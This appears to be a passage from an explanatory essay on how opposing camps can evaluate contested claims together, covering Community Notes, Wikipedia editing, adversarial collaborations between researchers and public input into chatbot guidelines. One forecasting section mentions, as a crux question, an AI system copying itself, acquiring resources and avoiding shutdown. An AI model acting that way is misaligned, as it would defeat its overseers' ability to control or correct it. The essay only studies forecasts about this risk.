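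New accounts are a particular weakness. Goyal and colleagues explain that the program treats a rater as politically neutral until it has enough ratings to estimate a leaning. It can't attribute a neutral rater's votes to politics, so those votes directly affect its estimate of a note's quality. They propose scoring each rater on how closely their ratings follow a note's estimated quality, after allowing for politics, and giving more weight to raters who score well. On 45 million real ratings, this method needed 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings to match the accuracy of X's method, and simulated attacks changed its scores less. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the eventual consensus because they had no independent record of which notes were right. If both camps share an error, the method would give more weight to the raters who make it.

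### Notes drafted by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI programs propose notes, while people still decide which ones appear by rating them. An early count in the Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote between 5 and 10 percent of the notes the public saw each day. By May 2026, eight accounts were writing just over half, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. The largest AI writer is X's own Community Writer, which wrote 52 percent of displayed notes according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

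AI notes also reach helpful status more often than human notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that 18.0 percent of AI notes and 8.9 percent of human notes did so from September 2025 to March 2026. Among notes that received a verdict, 88.8 percent of AI notes were judged helpful, compared with 68.5 percent of human notes. Raters praised the AI notes' directness, sources and neutral tone.

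Part of this success may come from choosing easier topics. X restricts how many notes a writer can submit if too few of them succeed, so writers have a reason to avoid politics. DiResta's program for correcting election rumours began to cover health partly to improve its success rate. Its notes on subjects such as the cause of body odour did well, but raters were hostile to its notes on the safety of COVID vaccines. A higher success rate also isn't evidence of greater accuracy, since raters in both camps may be swayed by a confident, neutral tone.

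The Community Writer is the closest system in public use to a chatbot trained with a bridging rule. Miller and colleagues report that contributors' ratings guide both its training and its operation, including which of its own notes it deletes. Having people check a sample of its political notes against public records would help show whether training on these ratings made the notes more accurate or only more acceptable to raters.

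X has also begun to combine AI and human writing in Collaborative Notes. An AI drafts a note when a user asks for one, and contributors then rate it and suggest changes (Social Media Today, *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes*). This brings the system closer to joint authorship, though contributors still don't have to settle their disagreements with one another.

YouTube, TikTok and Meta have copied the basic idea, according to Goyal and colleagues. Meta announced in 2025 that it would replace its American fact-checking programme with community notes. *Facebook Community Notes* reports that Meta's version also looks for agreement between people who normally disagree. But Indicator's *Tracking the AI takeover of Community Notes* points out that Meta and TikTok are less open with their data than X, so outsiders can't repeat most of these tests on them.

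### Opposed editors working on one article

Wikipedia's editors have to share a text, whereas Community Notes contributors mostly vote separately. One study suggests that political opponents share a text better than people who agree. *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2019) compared articles on politics, social issues and science by their editors' politics.

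The researchers inferred each editor's politics from how much they had contributed to articles on liberal and conservative subjects, and scored them from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). They measured a group's polarisation by the variance of its members' scores, because a divided group can have the same average as a moderate one. Two editors at −0.8 and two at +0.8 have an average of 0, as do four editors at 0, but the variance is 0.64 in the first group and 0 in the second.

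The researchers measured article quality by Wikipedia's own grades, which run from "stub" for a bare outline to "featured article" for the best work. More polarised groups tended to produce better articles. The pattern was strongest for political articles, but it also appeared for articles on social issues and even science.

The measure of editors' politics is rough. Among 118 editors who answered a survey, stated party correlated with the score at only about 0.35. An editor who spent years removing praise from articles about conservative politicians would be scored as a conservative. Random errors like this usually weaken a correlation rather than create one, so they don't explain the finding. The quality grades are a more serious limitation here, because they reward coverage, sourcing and good writing as well as accuracy. A featured article can still contain an error that editors on both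 sides missed.

Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles, offer a possible explanation. Polarised groups had longer and more argumentative discussions and appealed to Wikipedia's policies more often. An editor who expects an opponent to challenge a sentence has a reason to find a better source for it. If the opponent still finds a flaw, the editors can fix the sentence, whereas a low rating would only lower an average.

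A group without opponents can go badly wrong. For years, a small group of nationalist editors controlled the Croatian-language Wikipedia. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) compares it with neighbouring editions and reports that political divisions among the Serbian edition's editors were seen as a strength. The editions differed in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

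### Weighing sources instead of editors

The policies that editors cite help keep these arguments from becoming a vote. Under Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, editors should fairly represent the significant views in reliable sources and give each view space in proportion to its support there. The number of editors or members of the public who hold a view doesn't count.

In the earlier unemployment example, the two camps' beliefs averaged 7 percent and the official figure was 4 percent. Under Wikipedia's policy, an article on the subject should say 4 percent, even if no editor believed it beforehand. If economists disagreed about why the rate was that low, the article should describe the main explanations and give the most space to the one with the most support among economists. An article on the death penalty should report the arguments and who makes them without choosing a side.

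Wikipedia's sourcing policy addresses two problems that approval scores leave open. Editors can't present a popular falsehood as fact unless reliable sources support it, and they can include a well-documented truth without approval from the people who dislike it. But the policy depends heavily on which sources count as reliable. If most of those sources make the same mistake, even a group of editors with balanced views will repeat it when they follow the policy.

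Editors also argue about which sources are reliable. English Wikipedia keeps a public list of frequently disputed sources, with ratings based on discussion and consensus. People who think the list leans left have reason to care who took part in those discussions, since one camp could tilt thousands of articles by winning a few of them. A developer's rating guidelines have the same weakness if they name approved newspapers, and outsiders usually can't read the discussion that produced them.

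### People who choose their own opponents

No one assigns Wikipedia's editors to mixed or uniform groups, so it is hard to tell whether mixed groups cause articles to be better. A famous senator's article attracts editors from both parties, but it also attracts more readers and published sources, either of which could improve it. Researchers can adjust for what they have measured, such as the number of editors, but not for everything that makes a subject attractive to both camps. People who can't work with opponents also tend to leave, so the mixed groups that remain may consist of unusually patient people. If a developer put randomly chosen partisans together, they might fight over edits instead of cooperating.

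Some editors also choose their subjects by party. *Wikipedia and Westminster* (2020) found that some editors of articles about British members of Parliament worked mainly on Conservatives and others mainly on Labour members.

Community Notes has the same limitation. Its contributors are volunteers who choose which posts to write about and which notes to rate. By March 2025, 1 percent of those allowed to write notes had written 31 percent of all notes. The results therefore show how its rule works with a particular group of enthusiasts, and paid raters with assigned questions could behave quite differently.

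An experiment can avoid some of these problems. In *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026), participants wrote notes on political posts either alone or in teams, and raters found the teams' notes more helpful. Politically diverse teams did better than uniform ones on posts by Republicans, but diversity made no difference on posts by Democrats, so the evidence for diversity is weaker than in the Wikipedia study. The experiment again measured helpfulness, not accuracy. Working in a team also helped less when members knew one another's politics, so a developer who openly recruits people as representatives of opposed camps might lose some of the benefit.

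## Case reports: adversarial collaborations between researchers

Researchers in an adversarial collaboration try to agree, before they collect any data, on what evidence would settle their dispute. Wikipedia's editors seldom do this when they argue over a shared text. Researchers have used the method since the 1980s, mostly in psychology, and the published cases show fairly well what it can and can't do.

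### A dispute about setting goals

Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who both studied motivation at work, had conflicting evidence about whether people do better when they help set their own goals. Latham thought participation made little difference to commitment or performance, while Erez thought it mattered. SIOP's *It Was Science at Its Best*, a retrospective from an association of workplace psychologists, describes how they examined each other's studies. They then designed experiments together, with Edwin Locke as mediator.

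Latham, Erez and Locke published the four experiments in 1988 and traced most of the conflict to the instructions that people received. When assigning a goal, Erez stated it briefly, while Latham also gave a reason for it. Goals assigned with a reason worked about as well as goals that people had helped to choose, and goals assigned curtly worked less well. Both sets of earlier findings were therefore sound, but they depended on how the assigned goals were presented, which neither researcher had been testing.

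Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who later won a Nobel Prize in economics, gave the method its present name. He and two colleagues presented it as new in 2001. In an *Erratum* (2001) four months later, they said that Locke had told them it was not, and apologised to him, Latham and Erez.

### Linda the bank teller

Kahneman's dispute with Ralph Hertwig concerned a famous puzzle. People read about Linda, who is 31, outspoken and bright, and who cared about social justice as a student. Most then judge her more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this mistake a conjunction effect. They argued that people make it because they judge by resemblance, and Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller.

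Hertwig suspected that some people read "bank tellers and active feminists" as everyone in either group, the way "We invited friends and colleagues" covers both friends and colleagues. He had asked separate groups of students how many of 1,000 women like Linda fitted a description. The average estimate was 132 for "bank tellers" and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

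*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports an adversarial collaboration between Hertwig and Kahneman. Barbara Mellers served as a neutral arbiter, collecting the data and settling disagreements. Hertwig proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which is hard to misread. He predicted that this wording would eliminate the conjunction effect, while Kahneman predicted that the effect would remain.

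In the first experiment, each person estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description and, as a filler question, how many were high school teachers. Kahneman's prediction held. Hertwig then asked for an experiment without fillers, and his prediction held. Kahneman asked for a last experiment with five fillers, and the effect came back.

| Average estimate, out of 100 people like Linda | One filler | No filler | Five fillers |
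|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

The fillers mattered more than anyone had expected. Hertwig and Kahneman came to agree that a filler leads people to compare the descriptions, which makes the mistake more likely. Hertwig also accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the mistake, and Kahneman accepted that people stop judging by resemblance under some conditions. They still disagreed about the rest. Kahneman considered the ambiguity explanation "conclusively rejected" in the two experiments with fillers, while Hertwig thought ambiguity might still play a subtler part.

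Twenty years later, another team repeated part of the test on 1,032 people (*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*). The effect appeared again for Linda, with no sign that ambiguity explained it, which favours Kahneman. It did not appear for James, a second character from the 2001 experiments. James had also produced inconsistent results in 2001, so the original team was probably right to be cautious about how general the effect is.

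### The protocol and what each step guards against

Mellers and colleagues drew up eight suggestions for other researchers, based on Kahneman's original plan and what had gone wrong in their own project. They explain the purpose of some suggestions, and the others guard against familiar problems in research.

| Step | Problem it is meant to block |
|---|---|
| 1. Propose joint research instead of writing a critique, with a trusted arbiter if the differences are deep | Each side tests the other's theory under conditions that suit its own |
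| 2. Agree on a first study, and have the arbiter record which results would change each person's mind | People reinterpret their predictions once they know the results |
| 3. Repeat any disputed unpublished study under agreed conditions | One side relies on data that the other can't check |
| 4. Expect the first study to be inconclusive, and let each side propose one more | The side that likes the first result stops there, or the side that dislikes it demands endless follow-ups |
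| 5. Commit in advance to a joint article, with separate discussions of limited length if needed | One side writes up the findings in its own favour |
| 6. Give the arbiter control of the data, and the right to publish even if one side withdraws | The losing side buries the result |
| 7. Work quickly, to agreed deadlines | Delay breeds discord |
| 8. Give the arbiter the casting vote on where to publish, and warn editors against major revisions | A reviewer's demands reopen what the two sides have settled |

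The second step is probably the most important, because both sides have to complete it before they know the outcome. A researcher who has seen an unwelcome result can nearly always find a fault in the study, but that objection is much harder to make if the researcher approved the design beforehand and wrote down what this result would mean.

Several steps depend on the arbiter, who needs both sides' trust and a good deal of power. An arbiter who secretly favoured one theory could do more damage than either opponent.

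### Two theories of consciousness

The largest test of the method so far concerned how brain activity produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it across a wide network. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important in that network. In integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a network of neurons influences itself, and the theory's supporters expect to find this network mainly towards the back of the brain.

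Proponents of global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory worked with a group of neutral researchers, the Cogitate consortium, to choose predictions on which the two theories of consciousness differ. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, and Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

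The consortium recruited 256 people, who looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. It scanned 120 with fMRI, which shows where the brain is active. For another 102, it recorded magnetic signals outside the head, which show when the brain is active. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. Only neutral teams collected and analysed the data. For the two larger groups, these teams refined their analysis on a third of the participants and then ran it on the rest.

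| Question | Integrated information theory predicted | Workspace theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read what a person is seeing? | Best at the back of the brain | In the prefrontal cortex too | Both areas showed whether it was a face or an object, but the prefrontal cortex held little about which way a face was turned and nothing about whose it was |
| How does the brain maintain the image? | Steady activity at the back for as long as the image lasts | A burst in the prefrontal cortex when the image appears and another when it goes | Steady activity at the back, though not for the direction of a face; generally no second burst |
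| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back with each other, throughout | Areas at the back with the prefrontal cortex, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither |

The written predictions made these failures difficult to explain away. Workspace theorists could not blame insensitive equipment for the missing second burst, because it had detected the first burst in the prefrontal cortex and a second one elsewhere in the brain. Proponents of integrated information theory have a better excuse for the missing synchronisation, since only 12 of the electrodes inside people's heads were in the early visual areas where they expected it, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. On a second measure, which the researchers had not agreed in advance, the connections fitted workspace theory and were still too brief to fit integrated information theory.

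The design was also lenient toward both theories in places. A theory could pass the first test if researchers could read just one pair of categories, and the direction of one kind of image, from the area it predicted. The proponents of integrated information theory had also classed that prediction as non-critical, so its failure would have counted little against the theory.

The consortium listed the main challenges to each theory, let the proponents add their own interpretations and declined to name a winner. Neither side gave up its theory. Ferrante and colleagues had warned that this could happen, because a theorist can change which brain areas a theory involves while keeping its mathematical core. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the workspace theorists have since published their own reading of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information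 theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test both theories in monkeys and mice. Its authors include prominent supporters of each theory.

### Forecasting a catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. No experiment can settle this question yet. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that the concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance at 20 percent. The sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with strong records of predicting world events, put it at 0.12 percent.

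The participants could not test their predictions about 2100, so they looked for cruxes, meaning questions that will be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. This adapts the protocol's second step, using real events in place of an experiment.

One of the best cruxes was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* explains that theoretical arguments generally did not persuade the sceptics, but that a demonstration of dangerous abilities would. But the participants' estimates implied that learning the answer would narrow the 20-point gap between the two sides by only about one percentage point on average.

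Neither group moved much towards the other, but they were much closer on a broader question, the chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years, through extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median answer was 30 percent and the concerned group's was 40 percent. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI was dangerous was about how soon the danger would arrive and what form it would take.

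A larger concession would have been surprising, because nothing happened during the project that one group had predicted and the other had ruled out. The cruxes will prove useful only if people return to them in 2030 and revise their forecasts as they said they would.

### Politically charged questions

The most relevant cases for chatbots are those in which the researchers' conclusions have political consequences. In *Exploring Gender Bias in Six Key Domains of Academic Science* (2023), Stephen Ceci, Shulamit Kahn and Wendy Williams reviewed two decades of evidence on whether universities treat women in science unfairly. Ceci and Williams had argued that the system was largely fair, while Kahn had documented inequities in economics.

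Ceci, Kahn and Williams agreed on a conclusion for each of six areas of academic science. They found that women did as well as men in grant funding, journal acceptances and letters of recommendation, and had an advantage in hiring for tenure-track jobs. They also found bias against women in teaching ratings and salaries, though the pay gap was much smaller than people often claim. Kahn therefore endorsed a finding that hiring favoured women, and Ceci and Williams endorsed a finding of bias in pay. A single broad question, such as "Is academic science sexist?", would have made it easier for them to repeat their old positions.

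Bowes and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, examined whether conservatives are worse than liberals at changing their beliefs when the evidence changes. The competing hypotheses were that conservatives are more rigid, that the two sides are equally rigid, and that people at both extremes are the most rigid. In two studies with a total of 6,181 Americans, conservatism and extremism were each associated with rigidity, but the associations were very small and varied with how the researchers measured political views. The results give little support to sweeping claims that the other side is closed-minded.

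An unfinished collaboration shows that both sides can be wrong. Lee Jussim, a psychologist who studies stereotypes, describes it in an exchange with Clark and Ferguson in *Adversarial Collaborations*. Four researchers repeated a widely cited 2012 study that had found bias against women applying for science jobs. Jussim and one colleague doubted the finding would hold up. The other two thought it more likely to, but probably with a smaller effect. According to Jussim, the new, larger studies found bias against men instead. This is one participant's account of work still awaiting publication, so it deserves some caution. Jussim doubted the result would change many minds.

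### What the participants said afterwards

These cases are few and skewed towards successes, since collaborations that collapse seldom produce a paper. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, tried to assess the method more broadly by asking participants whether it had been worth it. They searched for every published adversarial collaboration that reported new data, added a few others they knew of, and contacted 87 people from 18 projects. Twenty-nine people from 13 projects replied, including three arbiters.

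Most of the researchers described the work as harder than their usual projects, and the extra effort came mainly at the start. Opponents often found that they had been using the same word for different things or measuring the same thing in different ways, and agreeing on a method could take a long time. Researchers most often reported no open conflict, and most of the rest described it as minor.

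A majority rated the results better than their other work, and nobody rated them worse. Twenty-seven of the 29 said they would do another adversarial collaboration, but nine of those attached conditions, such as choosing the opponent very carefully.

About 34 percent of respondents said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24 percent said nobody had, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Five people complained that their opponent had not changed their beliefs enough. No one reported that the results had favoured the other side more than their own. Both sides can't be right about this, so some of these scholars must have read the results in their own favour, even after agreeing on the test.

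The participants had other complaints. One expected that people who prefer easy experiments that confirm their views would ignore the paper. Another disliked the implication that an argument has exactly two sides. Many became more sceptical of research in general, because they saw how easily a team can design a study that supports its own view.

The survey can't show how often adversarial collaborations fail, because nobody who had abandoned one replied. Isch and colleagues did find one project whose members had given up on a joint paper and published separately. There are hints that failure is common. The blogger Scott Alexander ran two contests in which opponents wrote essays together, and a commenter in *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI* recalls that many teams dropped out. In *Why and How to Collaborate with Adversaries*, Clark also tells researchers that these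 projects are more likely to derail than ordinary ones.

The survey relied on people's ratings of their own work, and no independent judge compared the papers with similar ones by like-minded teams. Two of its three authors, Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock, founded a project that promotes the method. They are open about the survey's main weaknesses, but a test by sceptics would be more convincing.

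### Clark and Tetlock's case

Clark and Tetlock think the social sciences need adversarial collaboration partly because most researchers there share a political outlook. If nobody on a team wants a claim to be false, weak evidence for it can escape serious scrutiny for years. Other reforms don't fully solve this. Many researchers now preregister their studies, meaning they publish their methods before collecting data, but a like-minded team can preregister a test that its theory is almost bound to pass. An opponent who has to approve the test will usually notice that it is too easy.

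They also argue that the usual way of disagreeing wastes time. Two scholars can contradict each other for years while addressing separate audiences. Kahneman came to regret the hours he had spent on published replies to critics, and he wrote that hardly anyone admits an error in them. Jussim supports adversarial collaboration but disagrees with Kahneman about this, and thinks published criticism is often the best way to correct the record.

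The arbiters in the survey provide some of the best evidence for the argument about bias. They could see which choices each team would have made alone, and they reported that those choices would have led to confident and contradictory conclusions. With an opponent present, the teams used more careful methods and made more modest claims.

### Objections and replies

Chris Ferguson, a psychologist who has taken part in a couple of these projects, says they work best between people who like each other and are curious about whether they are right. In many fields the leading opponents have spent years trying to destroy each other's reputations, and he thinks it is a fantasy that they would choose to spend several more working together. Jussim's experience fits this. One of his collaborations began with a friendly invitation from a researcher whose findings on stereotypes seemed to conflict with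 his, and he took the invitation as a sign that there would be no lasting hostility.

Jussim replies that Ferguson has described a practical difficulty, not a flaw in the method, and that other reforms, such as sharing data, seemed hopeless for decades before they spread. Kahneman suggested that journal editors could require critics and their targets to make an honest attempt to work together. Ferguson doubts that it would be right to force people to do so.

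A friendly opponent can still hold strongly opposed views, so selection by temperament does limited harm. Selection by confidence is more serious because it would leave the weakest theories untested. Isch and colleagues suspect that people who fear their theory would fail are especially likely to decline, and suggest recruiting less prominent supporters of such a theory, who have less to lose.

The objection that an adversarial collaboration takes more work than an ordinary study is harder to answer. The Cogitate project needed dozens of researchers in several countries. Isch and colleagues reply that researchers recover some of the time later, because reviewers raise fewer objections and the debate after publication is more constructive, but they recommend the method only for selected disputes. Software may eventually reduce the work. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority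 salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes a recent project in which AI helped the opposed teams.

Critics can also point out that these collaborations take a lot of effort and often end in stalemate. Mellers and colleagues judge success by whether the work produces surprising results and new testable questions, and never promised agreement. Their standard is reasonable for science, where researchers can wait for the next experiment, but it is less useful to anyone who needs an answer by a deadline.

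Opponents may reach agreement by being vague. One participant in the survey said that both sides had perhaps "moved a little more towards a middle ground", which could mean that they had learned something or that they were just being polite. A joint conclusion is worth more if it could turn out to be false. The goal-setting researchers' conclusion meets this standard, because they predict that an assigned goal will work about as well as a chosen one if people hear a reason for it. So does Hertwig and Kahneman's agreement that fillers make the mistake about Linda more likely. The protocol helps by letting each side write a separate discussion, so that nobody has to blur a real disagreement to finish the paper.

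The method is weakest where the dispute is about values, or where the two sides can't agree on what counts as evidence. Heterodox Academy's *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship* (2026) says this plainly, although the organisation promotes the method. Ferguson adds that people who think a finding would lead to a bad policy may not want to help produce it. Heterodox Academy suggests looking for factual claims within the moral dispute. For example, people who disagree about the death penalty could design a study of deterrence together, though the moral question would remain.

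That answer doesn't help when the disagreement is about standards of evidence. The sceptics in the AI project wanted demonstrations, while the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments. After weeks of discussion they had not agreed on a common standard, though they had learned that this was one source of their disagreement.

### Narrower disagreement as the usual result

Someone who had arbitrated several projects told Isch and colleagues that nobody had entirely changed their mind. The arbiter added that the results had not warranted it, because both sides had usually been exaggerating. The cases above fit that description. Opponents came closest to full agreement in the goal-setting study, which concerned a difference that experiments could trace to specific instructions. In the other cases, they agreed on particular findings or on what would count as evidence, but kept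 most of their theories.

Adversarial collaboration can be valuable even if neither side changes its mind. A reader of the paper on academic science can see which claims of bias both sides accept and which they reject, without having to decide whom to trust. Opponents writing rating guidelines for a chatbot would need a similar list of what both sides accept and reject. However, a bias that both sides share can survive this process, just as it survives a balanced panel.

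## Trials and proposals: opponents writing guidelines for contested questions

All the raters on a panel follow the same guidelines, so guidelines that favour one side bias both camps' ratings in the same direction, and no mix of raters removes that bias.

Slanted guidelines can cause more error than a lopsided panel. Suppose raters score answers about the minimum wage from 0 to 10, under guidelines that penalize any answer treating job losses as a serious possibility. If every rater takes off 2 points, the panel's average for such an answer falls by 2 points, whoever the raters are. With the same individual noise as in the earlier examples, an evenly split panel of 50 would have an expected squared error of 2² + 4/50 = 4.08. Now suppose the guidelines are fair, but 80 percent of the 50 raters come from one camp and the two camps have opposite biases of 2 points. The remaining camp bias is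 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 points, so the expected squared error is only 1.2² + 4/50 = 1.52.

A slanted instruction can shift the average rating even if raters who dislike it follow it half-heartedly. If one camp takes off 2 points and an equally large opposing camp takes off only 1, the average falls by 1.5. The developer may not notice the slant, because raters who follow the same instruction tend to agree with one another, and agreement looks like a sign of quality.

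### A constitution chosen by public vote

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tested the effect of guidelines alone by training two chatbots that differed only in their written rules (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They used constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." Those picks then guide the chatbot's training, much as raters' choices would, so the list of principles, called a constitution, serves as rating guidelines.

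One chatbot had the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For the other chatbot's constitution, the researchers recruited 1,002 American adults matched to the population by age, gender, income and region. They did not select people by their politics, but left out anyone who hadn't recently read about or discussed generative AI.

Participants used Polis, an online tool for voting on short statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 30 statements before they could add their own, and they submitted 1,127 in total. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements that a written principle couldn't put into effect, which left 275.

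Software grouped the participants by placing people who voted alike close together on a two-dimensional map and then dividing the map into clusters. This produced two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The groups reflect votes about how AI should behave, so they may not match political parties.

The researchers scored each statement with a formula called group-aware consensus:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

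This is a bridging rule, because a statement needs support in both groups to score well. If 95 percent of the larger group and 45 percent of the smaller one agree with a statement, more than three quarters of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.43. The cut-off was 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85 percent of each group agree with it. The researchers set this cut-off by taking statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's constitution, so that training would work in the usual way.

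Two of the researchers' own starting statements contradicted each other. One was that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers left both out because neither had enough support in both groups.

Milder statements about the same values did pass. Under the public constitution, the model should prefer answers that encourage the common good and answers that respect human autonomy, but there is no rule for when the two conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. The constitution has a similar gap on factual questions. Under separate principles, the model should prefer facts over opinion, information that reflects all sides, and answers that acknowledge more than one correct answer. If a user asked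 whether unemployment had fallen, these principles could support either a plain answer or a vague one.

The public constitution nevertheless seems to have made the chatbot more likely to state facts. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the chatbot with the public constitution explained the evidence that it was real, while the other declined to give a view. It also reported the scientific consensus on climate change, on which the other again declined to give a view. These are only examples, and the researchers wrote some of their prompts to bring out differences.

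The broader tests found smaller effects. The two chatbots did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the one with the public constitution relied less on stereotypes in all nine social categories tested, including age and disability. The researchers also compared the chatbots' opinions with those of Americans from very conservative to very liberal. Changing the constitution did not measurably change which group the chatbot resembled most. It made the chatbot resemble every group slightly less, probably because the chatbot declined more often to give an opinion.

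The experiment therefore supports the claim that written rules can change a chatbot's behaviour even when its raters stay the same. It provides little evidence about what opponents could write together, because participants wrote statements alone and never discussed them. Voting removed the rules they disagreed on, and they had no chance to negotiate better ones.

### Letting AI agents argue for people

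Organising a discussion among thousands of people is hard. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could take part on people's behalf. In their main experiment, 746 Americans each tried three ways of dividing a budget among four priorities in AI safety. They did so in random order and on different topics. On privacy, for example, the priorities included limiting government surveillance and requiring consent for the use of personal data.

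| Process | What the person did | Who wrote the policy | Average satisfaction, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Discussed the budget with four AI agents playing other people | A separate AI, which revised its draft after each round | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | Gave an interview to an AI agent, which then joined the discussion in their place | A separate AI, which revised its draft after each round | 6.9 |
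| Single AI | Gave an interview to an AI | The same AI, without any discussion | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 percent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68 percent figure appears to come from a separate questionnaire. On the 10-point scale in the table, agents closed only about half of the satisfaction gap.

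People also changed their own budgets slightly more after direct discussion (by 15.4 percentage points on average) than after an agent spoke for them (13.9). Some participants thought their agents gave in too easily, and one felt theirs was "steamrolled".

This complaint fits the results of a larger experiment without human participants. In 5,947 simulated discussions, an agent had more influence over the final budget if it was instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state its preferences in numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later, or if they ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 instead of any of the other four models. Arguing from logic rather than personal stories made no detectable difference. If people behave similarly, joint guidelines could end up closer to the views of the more stubborn opponent, even if the other has better evidence.

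The experiment came closer to joint drafting than the public constitution did, because each round of argument could change the text. But no participant discussed anything with another person, and the researchers did not match people with opponents. The researchers measured satisfaction and fairness, which matter when deciding how to spend a budget but would not show whether guidelines for a factual question were accurate.

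### OpenAI's public trials

OpenAI publishes its guidelines for chatbot behaviour as the Model Spec. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about as many people across 19 countries. Each survey participant ranked four answers to at least five prompts, explained their choices and wrote criteria for judging the answers. Participants did not edit or vote on the Model Spec itself.

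OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and the disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Agreement was therefore below the average on the subjects where opposed camps are most likely to disagree.

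OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, a model proposed changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read people's responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's explanations supported them. Staff then adopted some proposals, postponed some and rejected others. OpenAI looked for preferences that people shared and left their disagreements for later research. It did not ask participants whether the proposed rules reflected what they meant.

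One project that OpenAI funded in 2023 came closer to joint drafting. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help govern AI, and Moats and Ganguly (2024) reviewed the results in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* Most teams had people vote on statements, much as in the Anthropic experiment. The Common Ground team instead put people into video calls of three or four, where a chatbot facilitated and each group decided on its principles together. Participants mostly enjoyed the calls and said they learned from them. But the team assigned people to groups at random, so some groups may have contained no real opponents.

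Two other teams avoided broad principles. Case Law for AI had people choose between a chatbot's possible answers in specific situations. One case involved a guest who refused to leave an apartment, and the team could change details such as the state or the length of the stay to see whether the preferred answer changed. Recursive Public grouped related statements and displayed the range of opinion, because its members worried that a search for consensus would hide that range. They used the display to start negotiations rather than to produce finished rules.

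Moats and Ganguly object that nothing the teams produced was binding on OpenAI, and they quote a participation specialist who calls such exercises "market research". They also report that many of the team members they interviewed thought OpenAI had little interest in the results. That is only those members' impression, but OpenAI's staff also kept every decision about the Model Spec in the later survey.

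### What companies disclose about their advisers

Public trials are occasional, so a company's ordinary process for writing guidelines matters more. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes one such process. Anyone at the company can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, dozens of employees have written parts of it, and a group from different departments approves the final text. OpenAI also considers public feedback, but its account does not describe choosing writers or reviewers for their opposed political views. Staff from the legal, research and product departments have different priorities but could easily share a political outlook.

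Anthropic's constitution for the earlier experiment drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, industry practice and other organisations' proposals. According to Huang and colleagues, a small group of developers chose its principles. Using varied sources does not give opponents a say in the writing, because the people who choose the sources also decide which parts to use.

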